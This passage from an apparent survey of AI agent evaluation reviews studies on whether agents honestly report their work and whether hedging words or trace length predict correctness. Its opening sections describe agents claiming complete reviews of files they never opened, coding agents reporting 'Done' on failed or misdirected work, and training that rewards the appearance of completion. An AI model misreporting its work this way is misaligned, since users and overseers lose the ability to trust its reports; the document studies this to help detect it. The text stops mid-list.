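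### OverclaimBench: did the agent do what it says it did?

An agent can also misreport its work when the result is acceptable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which compares what agents say they read with what they actually read. Its five review jobs include a security audit of 100 code files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and each job contains one to four planted defects. The prompts ask the agent to explain the scope of its review and do not pressure it to lie.

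The benchmark generously counts a file as read if a single line unique to that file appears in the output of any tool the agent used. When an agent missed at least one file, a language model compared its report with the list of unread files and decided whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or claimed to have reviewed everything. Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, with 20 runs per job, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs.

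| Result | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

68% of reviews were incomplete, and 80% of those were misleading, either because they didn't disclose the gap or because they included a false claim. Every run ended on its own, so a score that rewards a normal stop would have given complete and incomplete reviews the same score. The agent's claim of completeness was also unreliable. Even if all 366 complete reviews had come with one, only 47% of such claims would have been true. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported reading them all in full.

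Counting only explicit false claims would understate how often some models mislead. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, by far the lowest rate, but it didn't mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete reviews. GPT-5.6-luna either made a false claim or didn't mention the gap in 96% of its incomplete reviews.

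A further experiment used six of the models in 1,200 runs. Half of the runs required the agent to delegate part of the reading to subagents (helper agents with their own sessions), and half forbade it. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, so a user with an incomplete review would have even less chance of learning about the gap from the agent. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of runs to about 30%, because so many more reviews were complete.

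We can't assume these rates hold for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. The judge that classified the reports gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of incomplete runs, but that consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were right.

### Coding agents' work reports

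Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They started with cases in which a developer challenged a statement and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They checked each claim by comparing the report with the request and the record of the agent's actions, rather than taking the admission as proof. They set aside 56 claims they couldn't settle from the record, and two authors independently sorted the remaining 339.

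Of these, 235 claims (69%) overstated success. The overstatements fall into three groups, and two claims belong to more than one.

- In 110, the agent said the work was complete when a required part was missing. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different repository from the one the developer's pull request used.
- In 71, the agent promised behavior that failed under some condition the promise covered. An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still asked for 100 results.
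- In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. A plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a simulated client, and the agent said it should start normally. It hung when the user tried it.

The other claims misdescribed an observation (45), credited work to the wrong place or version (28) or gave a faulty technical explanation (42), and some again fell into more than one group. Many of these agents had done real work and run real checks, so a technical signal would have supported their false reports.

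Cases that start with a complaint can't show how common the problem is, since someone had to notice it first. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 435 reports, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). One wrong count in an otherwise accurate report was enough to include it, even if the task had succeeded, so the 37% is not a rate of false success.

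There is weaker evidence of a similar pattern in scientific agents. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on requests from users of their company's research product. Overclaiming was the most common fault, marked in 31.4% of assessments. Language models made those assessments, and Advani's results give some reason to doubt how well they can tell false claims from true ones.

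### Why agents report success they haven't achieved

Smyth and colleagues favor the explanation that training rewards the appearance of completion. If the grader sees only a convincing summary, an agent that claims to have read 240 files gets the same reward as one that read them, with far less work. Admitting that some files were unread might even lower the agent's reward. They also suggest a variant in which the grader makes no mistakes. If training tasks are always easy enough to finish, the model always both does the work and claims to have done it, so it may learn the claim as the goal, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs.

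Smyth and colleagues tested neither version. They compared finished models, no two of which differed only in what training rewarded. The supporting evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributes false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI says it reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The GPT-5.6 models, which were released after that work, misled in 94% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that the training failed, since nobody knows how the models would have behaved without it.

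Yang and colleagues cite a closer example from a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the output of tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The assurances raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Training on a judge's scores can therefore produce empty assurances, though this model was simulating tools, not reporting on its own work. Some judges are also less susceptible to empty persuasion. In another experiment they cite, a fixed persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

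Smyth and colleagues ruled out lack of room as the reason agents based on proprietary models skipped files, because every job fit within each model's context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Lack of ability also explains little, since among incomplete reviews the stronger models in a family were about as misleading as the weaker ones.

It is unclear how task difficulty affects false reports of success. Among AppWorld failures with an explicit status, the share that agents reported as successes fell from 88% at the easiest level to 70% at the hardest. We would expect the opposite if agents faked completion when the work became demanding. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made fewer app calls than agents that admitted failure, 23 against 37 on average, which looks more like stopping early than giving up on hard work. Difficulty was not assigned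 at random, so other differences between the tasks could explain why the share fell.

Whether an agent reports failure can depend more on the software around the model than on the model's training. The two AppWorld designs that never wrote "fail" used the same model families as the two that sometimes did.

### When the flag is informative

An admission of failure is much stronger evidence than a claim of success. In AppWorld, agents in the two designs that allowed them to report failure wrote "fail" 454 times, and according to Advani's totals, all 454 runs had failed. Two of his tables divide these runs slightly differently between the designs, so the match may be off by a run or two. The base value of 0.3 for reported failures would have been far too high for these runs.

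A reported failure is weaker evidence of a real one when the agent often has to refuse requests, as an airline's agent does. Suppose that 60% of runs succeed, that the agent ends 45% of failed runs with "done", and that a crude classifier logs 10% of successes as failures because the agent correctly refused. Out of 100 runs, 28 would then be logged as failures, and 6 of those (21%) would really be successes. Separating "I couldn't do this" from "the policy doesn't allow this" in the status field would remove most of that error.

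A claim of success becomes strong evidence when something other than the agent confirms it. Orzechowski and colleagues put a small program between the agent and the user that withheld the "done" message until it had detected the required state. The program ran outside the agent's session, read the storage service every three seconds, and tested a condition that the agent hadn't written. If the agent had used the wrong identifier, the system reran it with the right one. If the service was slow, the system waited and checked again. All 106 included runs on the healthy service ended in a confirmed completion, and later readings agreed with every completion the program had accepted. Runs that the program couldn't confirm ended with the label "unverified".

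The later readings tested the same condition as the program, so they couldn't have revealed that the condition was badly chosen. For example, if the condition is that a file of the right size exists, a corrupted file of that size passes.

The confirmation must also be about what the agent changed. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it tested the old version, which was still running. The equivalent mistake for a flight change would be to confirm that the customer has a valid booking without checking that it is for the new flight.

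## Do hedging words in the final message show how likely the agent is to be right?

A count of hedging words can predict failure only if it reflects how much doubt the message expresses and agents express more doubt in runs that fail. Suppose the count correlates at 0.6 with the doubt a reader would find in the message, and this doubt correlates at 0.3 with failure. If the count is related to failure only through this doubt, its correlation with failure is $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$.

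Anyone trying to improve such a score should therefore find out which correlation is weak. A longer word list, or a model that rates tone, can measure expressed doubt more accurately, but neither can detect doubt that the agent never expressed.

### What a word count gets wrong

The table shows six constructed messages, scored with a short list that contains "may", "might", "could", "probably", "doubt" and "not sure".

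| Final message | Matches | What the matched word does |
|---|---|---|
| "Your flight is changed. You may bring one bag free of charge." | 1 | Grants permission |
| "There is no doubt that your refund went through." | 1 | Expresses certainty, because "no" reverses it |
| "You wrote that you 'might' need a later flight, so I booked a flexible ticket." | 1 | Repeats the customer's doubt |
| "Your flight is changed. Could I help with anything else?" | 1 | Makes an offer polite |
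| "Your flight is changed. The airport will probably be busy that morning." | 1 | Expresses real doubt, but not about the booking |
| "I submitted the change, but the page timed out before it showed a confirmation number." | 0 | No listed word, though the booking is in doubt |

If every agent also sets its status to "done", the 0.9 and 0.1 rule from earlier gives the first five messages a score of 0.8 and the last one 0.9, even though only the last one includes a reason to doubt the booking.

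Skipping quoted text and applying a negation rule like the earlier one would remove some of these errors. Uses of "may" that grant permission are harder to filter out, because only the rest of the sentence distinguishes "You may board at noon" from "You may have paid twice". The program could discount the remark about the busy airport only if it had access to the customer's request. A longer list of hedging words would not catch the timeout, because the message contains only a report of the event, and readers have to draw the conclusion themselves.

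A language model can recognize hedges better than a fixed list can. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to pick out and standardize the hedges in other models' answers. On 300 hand-annotated samples, it found every marked hedge, and 97% of its picks were correct. The answers were easy to process because the prompt had asked for short replies with at most one hedge per sentence. An agent's final message can run to several paragraphs, and a hedge in it may not be about the task.

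### How confident does a sentence sound to people?

Human ratings are the natural standard for how confident a text sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from certainty to refusal. Five online workers rated how confident each of 10,000 sampled sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers used part of the results to test several ways of predicting the average rating.

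| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked how decisive the sentence is | 278 | 17 |
| GPT-5, direct prompt | 183 | 14 |
| Small model trained on sentences written to order at each level | 85 | 9 |
| The same small model trained on human ratings | 51 | 7 |

The typical error is the square root of the preceding figure. The small model runs locally and scored a whole benchmark in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes.

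The comparison favors the small model somewhat. Tao and colleagues dropped any rating more than one standard deviation from the average for the sentence's intended level, which left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. They then tested only on the 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings. This removed most of the disagreement between readers, so the 7-point error applies to sentences that people read in much the same way. The small model was also trained on ratings filtered the same way, so it could learn the filtered scale, while GPT-5 could not. The comparison didn't include a word list, so we can't tell from it how much worse a simple count of hedging words would be.

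Readers often disagree about a hedge. Tao and colleagues give the example "I believe the answer is apple", for which they consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep that disagreement instead of averaging it away. They rate the whole statement, because several cues can occur together and the context affects how people read them. Three small language models stand in for readers, and each rates the statement three times. A Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, summarizes the nine ratings with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

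$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \kappa = \alpha + \beta, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}$$

The mean $\mu$ is how confident the statement sounds on average, and the concentration $\kappa$ measures how closely the ratings agree. At a mean of 0.7, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.10 when $\kappa = 20$ and 0.26 when $\kappa = 2$. A word count would give two such statements the same score. The method's weak point is its panel of three language models, which may agree where people would disagree, or disagree where people would agree.

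### "Very likely" from a person and from a model

Models don't use hedging phrases as people do, so even a perfect measure of how confident a sentence sounds to people could mislead. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used studies in psychology and decision science to compile a table of the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions. Each value is based on an average of 336 human ratings. People take "very likely" to mean about 85% and "I think" to mean 63%.

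An answer's score is the average value of all the expressions of confidence in it, because earlier research found that listeners do roughly the same. Adding "very likely" to a sentence that contains "I think" raises its average from 0.63 to 0.74, whereas a method that counts both expressions as hedges would lower the score.

Duan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include such expressions in their answers and used the human table to predict which answers were right. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On school science questions, GPT-4o's phrases predicted correctness better than two standard methods, one based on token probabilities and one on repeated sampling. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4o's wrong answers tended to sound more confident than its right ones (AUROC 0.41).

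They then fitted a separate table to each model. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar c$ is the average value of the expressions in the answer, the fit chooses the values that minimize

$$-z\log \bar c - (1-z)\log(1-\bar c)$$

averaged over the training answers. This loss is small when right answers get high averages and wrong answers get low ones. On the math problems, the fitted table raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6. The table below compares some of the human values with the values fitted to GPT-4o on the science questions.

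| Expression | People | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| think | 0.490 | 0.645 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The values in the right-hand column, which Duan and colleagues describe as GPT-4o's probabilities, come from the model's record of right and wrong answers, not from probabilities it stated. They probably aren't success rates either. Every value published for GPT-4o is a multiple of 1/31, with the lowest expression at exactly 0 and the highest at exactly 1. Fitted values would show that pattern if someone had rounded them to two decimals and then stretched a range of 0.31 to run from 0 to 1. If so, 0.355 doesn't mean that 35.5% of the "very likely" answers were right, and the original gaps between expressions were about a third as large as the published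 ones.

The order of the expressions is still informative, and it differs from the human order. People rank "very likely" well above "I think", but the fit ranks it well below. The value for "likely" is also doubtful, because the fit pulls similar expressions together to steady the estimates for rare ones, and it seems to measure similarity by shared three-letter sequences. By that measure, "likely" and "unlikely" are similar.

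The fitted tables carried over between models to some extent. When Duan and colleagues fitted a table to one model and tested it on another, the AUROC on the science questions was between 0.60 and 0.72. They conclude that models express doubt in similar ways, but not similar enough for a single table to work for all of them.

### How often are answers with a given phrase right?

A phrase doesn't have to mean the same to a model as to a person. If a model's answers containing "fairly certain" are right 80% of the time on every kind of question, an evaluator can read the phrase as 0.8, whatever people take it to mean. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this success rate the marker confidence of the phrase. For a phrase $W$, a dataset $D$ and a model $M$, it is

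$$\text{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{\text{correct answers containing } W}{\text{all answers containing } W}$$

The researchers measured marker confidence for seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open models, on seven question-answering datasets that range from common sense to medicine and case law. They prompted the models to express their confidence in words. They then calculated each phrase's marker confidence on one part of a dataset and used it as the confidence score for new answers.

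The ECE averaged 8.2% when the new answers came from the same dataset and 17.7% when they came from a different one. Asking the models for a number gave an ECE of 16.6%, so phrases did better than numbers within the same dataset and slightly worse across datasets. The comparison is uneven because the phrase scores had been fitted to labelled answers and the numbers had not.

The 8.2% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a constant score equal to the dataset's average success rate would have an ECE close to zero.

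Other results by Liu and colleagues suggest that the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. If phrases had stable meanings, ranking them by success rate would give a similar order on every dataset. The rank correlation between datasets averaged only 0.21, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation, and the best model reached 0.37. The success rate of a given phrase varied across datasets with a standard deviation of about 23% of its mean, which is 16 percentage points for a phrase that is right 70% of the time on average.

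Small samples explain some of this variation. The analysis included any phrase that occurred at least ten times, and with ten answers and a true rate of 70%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 14 points. But the variation was just as large when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases that occurred at least 100 times, so most of it must have another cause. Dataset difficulty is a good candidate, because a phrase's success rate rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. Answers of all kinds are more often right on easy questions, including those that contain "fairly certain".

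An airline's table of phrases built on seat changes could therefore be badly wrong for refunds. Larger and more accurate models used phrases more consistently, which is some reason for optimism about newer models, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

Liu and Cohan studied 13 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They compared the phrases in the models' answers with how consistent the models were, rather than how often they were correct. For each sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had a language model judge how many contradicted it. If 2 of 10 contradict it, the sentence's internal confidence is 0.8. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time would get an internal confidence of 1 despite being wrong.

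The pattern across datasets was similar. A phrase's usual internal confidence differed from the confidence of new sentences containing it by 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. The order of the phrases at first looked much more stable than in the 2025 study, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for most models.

Much of that steadiness came from sentences without any hedge, which the analysis treated as one more phrase. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected. Most of these models were thus fairly consistent in whether they hedged but much less so in which hedge they used. That favors a yes-or-no hedging feature over a scale with a separate value for each phrase, at least for predicting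 consistency.

### When an answer contains no hedging word

Counts from *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) show that hedging gives a limited indication of whether an answer is right. Pham Van and Tran gave two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B, questions with supporting facts, some of which were missing or wrong. Each answer had one part that reported the supplied facts and another that began "As far as I know". The table groups the answers by the model's wording and shows how often the "As far as I know" part was right.

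| Wording | Qwen answers | Right | Llama answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedging word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

For both models, accuracy falls as the wording becomes more doubtful. Qwen's confident answers were right almost three times as often as its "not sure" answers. But coverage is limited, as Pham Van and Tran point out. Qwen used none of these expressions in 67% of its answers, and those answers were right 58.7% of the time, slightly below its overall accuracy of 62%. Llama's accuracy on answers without these expressions was also close to its average.

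The absence of a hedge was therefore almost no evidence of success, but a rule that starts at 0.9 and subtracts for hedging words treats it as strong evidence. Of Qwen's 1,758 unhedged answers, 58.7% were right. Scoring each of them at 0.9 gives an average Brier score of 0.34, while scoring each at 0.587 gives 0.24 (lower is better). At the airline's costs from earlier, staff should check all of these answers, since 41% were wrong, but a score of 0.9 gives them no reason to.

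By these counts, Qwen gave about 993 wrong answers, of which 726 (73%) were plain, with neither hedging nor confident wording, 126 had confident wording and 141 (14%) were hedged. A score based only on hedges, which treats confident and plain answers alike, has an AUROC of 0.55 for Qwen and 0.60 for Llama. Ranking confident answers first, plain ones second and hedged ones last raises both figures to 0.62. For Qwen, confident wording was more useful than hedging, mainly because Qwen used it more often. A rule built on these data would give a plain answer the average success rate, raise the score for "I am confident" and lower it for "not sure".

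These counts are a favorable case because the model was given reliability estimates and instructed to match its wording to them. Before each answer, it received notes of its own relevant knowledge. A separate small model, trained on labelled examples, had estimated how reliable each note was and attached "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly" to it. The table shows that hedges can convey reliability when someone supplies that information, but not that a model would hedge in the right places on its own. The counts also overstate the independent evidence, since each question appeared up to four times with different supporting facts.

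The same answers included a field that gave a clearer warning than the hedges. In it, the model had to state whether the supplied facts agreed with its own knowledge. Qwen recorded a conflict in 77% of cases where the supplied facts were wrong and 13% where they were right. For Llama, the figures were 46% and 14%. A list of hedging words would miss "the record shows Friday, but the ticket shows Saturday", which a customer would want to know. A developer who can change the agent's output format could ask for such conflicts in a separate field.

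### Do models hedge without being asked?

Developers who infer confidence from old logs usually work with agents that nobody told to hedge. Tao and colleagues tested the effect of such an instruction by asking ten models short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, once with a plain prompt and once with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. Their small tone-rating model scored each answer, and they measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Results for six of the ten models appear below.

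| Model | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, told to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With the plain prompt, seven of the ten models scored between 0.47 and 0.55, which is about as good as guessing. The instruction raised the average from 0.56 to 0.68. Since the same model rated the tone of both sets of answers, the improvement must come from how the models wrote. For most of them, a better tone rater would have found little in the answers to the plain prompt to show whether they were right.

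Even these figures overstate how well hedging words predict correctness. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal such as "I don't know the answer" as a confidence of 0. A refusal can't be a right answer, so every refusal improves the AUROC. They don't report the AUROC without refusals, so part of GPT-5-mini's strong result could come from declining to answer.

All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may hedge more usefully. Training can change how a model hedges. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 examples whose wording was more doubtful when the model's repeated answers disagreed more. With the plain prompt, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58.

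A developer can also add the hedges afterwards. Yeh and colleagues estimate how confident an answer sounds, adjust that estimate using labelled answers, and have a model rewrite the text with hedges that match the adjusted value. When trained and tested on the same benchmark, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by about 40% on each of three benchmarks. These hedges are useful for readers, but an evaluator gains nothing by inferring confidence from them, because the adjusted number already exists and putting it into words can only make it less precise.

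### What misplaced hedges cost the reader

Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which users' reliance on an AI system depended on how confident it appeared, and in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved users' accuracy. If the hedges are unreliable, responding to them leads users to reject correct answers.

In Pham Van and Tran's data, a reader who rejected every answer that Llama hedged with "I believe", "not sure" or a similar phrase would avoid about 402 wrong answers but lose 319 right ones, and would still accept 575 wrong ones. With Qwen, the same reader would avoid 141 wrong answers, lose 78 right ones and accept 852 wrong ones. Pham Van and Tran did not test whether real people notice the hedges or act on them.

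Whether a reader gains by rejecting hedged answers depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, rejecting Llama's hedged answers helps slightly overall, but only because of the "not sure" group. Llama's "I believe" answers were right 51% of the time, so rejecting them does marginally more harm than good. If a booking agent writes "I believe your flight is changed", the customer may just call to check, and the airline pays for an unnecessary call if the change went through.

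Yeh and colleagues propose a measure of how misleading the tone of a single answer is. It treats the panel's ratings as a reader's belief that the answer is right, $S = \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$, and updates that belief once the truth is known, by adding 1 to $\alpha$ if the answer was right or to $\beta$ if it was wrong. The measure is the size of the change, multiplied by how firmly the reader held the original belief:

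$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot \text{KL}(S^* \,\|\, S)$$

Here $S^*$ is the updated belief, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In one test, wrong answers rated confident every time scored 2.93 on average. Right answers that sounded doubtful scored 0.55, so the measure also penalizes needless hedging, though much less. The formula multiplies by agreement, so it was bound to penalize the confident wrong answers most, yet Yeh and colleagues take the order of these scores as evidence that the measure works. Only a study with human readers could show whether the measure predicts their behavior.

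### From question answering to agents

All six studies tested models on answers to single questions. None of them ran an agent that used tools over several steps, so their success rates for particular phrases should not be applied to agents' closing messages.

Hedging could be a weaker signal of correctness for agents than for models that answer factual questions from memory. A model answering from memory may have some indication that its memory is poor, such as giving different answers when asked again. An agent can fail because a booking tool accepted the wrong identifier and returned no error. Nothing the agent has read gives it a reason to hedge, so its final message will sound the same as after a successful run. Hedging could also be a stronger signal for agents, because they sometimes see direct evidence of failure, such as an error message, and may mention it.

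Closing messages are also longer than the answers in these studies. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the answers brief, and warn that the confidence of a long text can't be inferred from its phrases alone. A message about a flight change, a refund and a seat request may hedge only one of them, while the outcome label covers all three.

The closest evidence from agents comes from the customer-service runs described earlier, in which Advani's word-based classifier separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The wording of those runs therefore contained information about whether the agent had succeeded. But a classifier can give weight to any word that goes with failure, so the result doesn't show that hedging words were responsible, or that a hand-made list would have worked.

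A developer can measure an agent's marker confidence directly by grouping labelled runs by the phrases in their closing messages and calculating each group's success rate. This takes many labelled runs when a phrase is rare. Estimating a success rate near 30% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 84 runs that contain the phrase. If "not sure" appears in about 4% of the agent's messages, as "not sure" and "possibly" did in Qwen's answers, the developer needs roughly 2,200 labelled runs to estimate its success rate that precisely.

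## Are hedging words in the reasoning trace a better signal?

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can contain doubts that the final message leaves out. The model writes the trace before settling on an answer, and the message afterwards for a reader who wants the result. For example, an airline agent working out a baggage fee might write "maybe gold members get a second free bag" in its trace, never resolve the question, and then tell the customer "Your fee is $35." Searching only the message for hedging words would miss that doubt.

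Hedges are too rare in final answers to catch most errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), for example, 75% of wrong answers contained none. But many models hedge so often in their reasoning traces that a single "maybe" means little, so a useful score has to depend on which words appear, how many there are, or whether there are none.

Traces are also incomplete. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) put hints to the answer into math and logic prompts and found that models often adopted a plain hint without mentioning it. A trace that contains no hedging may omit the step the answer depended on.

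### Words that go with wrong answers

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) collected full traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks. The models solved about 70% of the 4,428 math problems in Omni-MATH, but about 9% of 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set that covers many subjects.

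They first measured the hedging rate, which is the share of sentences in a trace that contain at least one hedge from a fixed list. A higher hedging rate was weakly correlated with lower accuracy. On Omni-MATH the correlation was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam it was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the Claude figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlations may be weak partly because the list includes words such as "should", "would" and "rather", which often don't express doubt.

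For each common word in the traces, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then compared the accuracy of answers whose trace contained that word with the model's overall accuracy. The table shows some of their ratios for DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH as percentages.

| Word in the trace | Answers that were right |
|---|---|
| guess | 30% |
| complexity | 36% |
| stuck | 37% |
| hard | 47% |
| likely | 53% |
| possibly | 55% |
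| could | 63% |
| All answers | 72.5% |

"Guess" and "stuck" were much stronger signs of a wrong answer than ordinary hedges, and neither is on the twelve-entry list by van Nuenen and Sachdeva described earlier. But the 25 words most consistently linked to wrong answers also include "four", "positions" and "combination", which express no doubt. These words probably mark types of problem that are hard for the models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 78% of the algebra problems but only 58% of those in discrete mathematics, where such words are common. Difficulty could also explain part of the link between "guess" and wrong answers.

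The simplest score in the study marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On Omni-MATH it flagged 61% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.65. On Humanity's Last Exam it flagged 66% and 44%, for an AUROC of 0.61. At the models' real success rates, an unflagged answer would be right about 81% of the time on Omni-MATH but only about 14% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, so an answer without these words is still probably wrong when the task is far too hard for the model.

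Even these figures probably overstate how well the rule works, because the researchers chose the words using results from both models and both benchmarks, and they don't describe excluding the test answers from that choice. They also report that the rule did far better than the models' stated confidence. However, their confidence method randomly labeled each answer correct or incorrect, using the percentage the model had stated as the probability of "correct". The models usually stated high percentages, so the method labeled nearly every answer correct. Using a well-chosen cutoff for the stated percentage might have worked better.

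### Longer traces fail more often

A developer can also estimate confidence from the trace's length instead of its words. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) treats shorter traces as more confident. It tests six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten question sets. The table shows average AUROCs for the larger models and for the model they were built from, when the prompt also asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage (verbalized confidence).

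| Model | Trace length | Verbalized confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, without reasoning training | 0.598 | 0.684 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 0.685 | 0.724 | 0.746 |

To combine the two signals, Devic and colleagues rescaled each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added them. Across three prompts, the sum outperformed each signal alone in 110 of 120 tests on the four reasoning models.

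Length complicates any count of hedging words, because a longer trace has room for more of them. For OpenThinker2, counting the single best word for each question set gave an average AUROC of 0.724, almost the same as length in the same experiment (0.728). The best word was "maybe" on seven of the ten sets. The 0.724 is somewhat inflated, because Devic and colleagues picked each set's word from 50 candidates after seeing the results. The total count of those 50 words was also closely correlated with length, with a typical rank correlation above 0.8. A raw count of hedges may therefore measure little more than length.

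*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a regression to compare traces of similar length on the same problem. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, traces that led to wrong answers had about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than traces that led to right ones, a statistically significant difference. A second group of tasks showed a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Hedging thus seems to carry some information beyond length and difficulty, though only one of the two sets of tasks provides clear evidence for this.

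Trace length has weaknesses too. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), it predicted correctness very well on the math benchmark MATH-500, with AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929 for eight models. On a benchmark that wasn't used to fit the score, the AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220. Length also worked as well for models without reasoning training as for those with it, which contradicts Devic and colleagues' conclusion that the signal appears only after such training. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, but the two groups overlapped too much for length to show whether a particular trace was right.

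One possible explanation for the link is that GRPO, a common training method, penalizes wrong answers less if they are longer. Devic and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO and with a version that removes this bias. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with the other version, so the bias can't be the whole explanation.

### How SELFDOUBT builds its word lists

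A model that writes "maybe" and then checks the point has less reason for doubt than one that moves on without checking. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) builds a score on this idea by comparing the number of hedging words in a trace with the number of words that suggest checking. Each model gets its own word lists because models phrase their doubts differently.

1. Ask four language models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when uncertain and 50 that they use when testing an answer. Keep a word if at least three of the four models named it in at least three of their five replies.
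2. Convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. In each group, keep the ten words closest to the group's average. The hedging words include "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the checking words include "check", "verifying" and "prove".
3. Collect 90 traces from the model that the score is for. Nobody needs to know which answers were right. List every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine traces.
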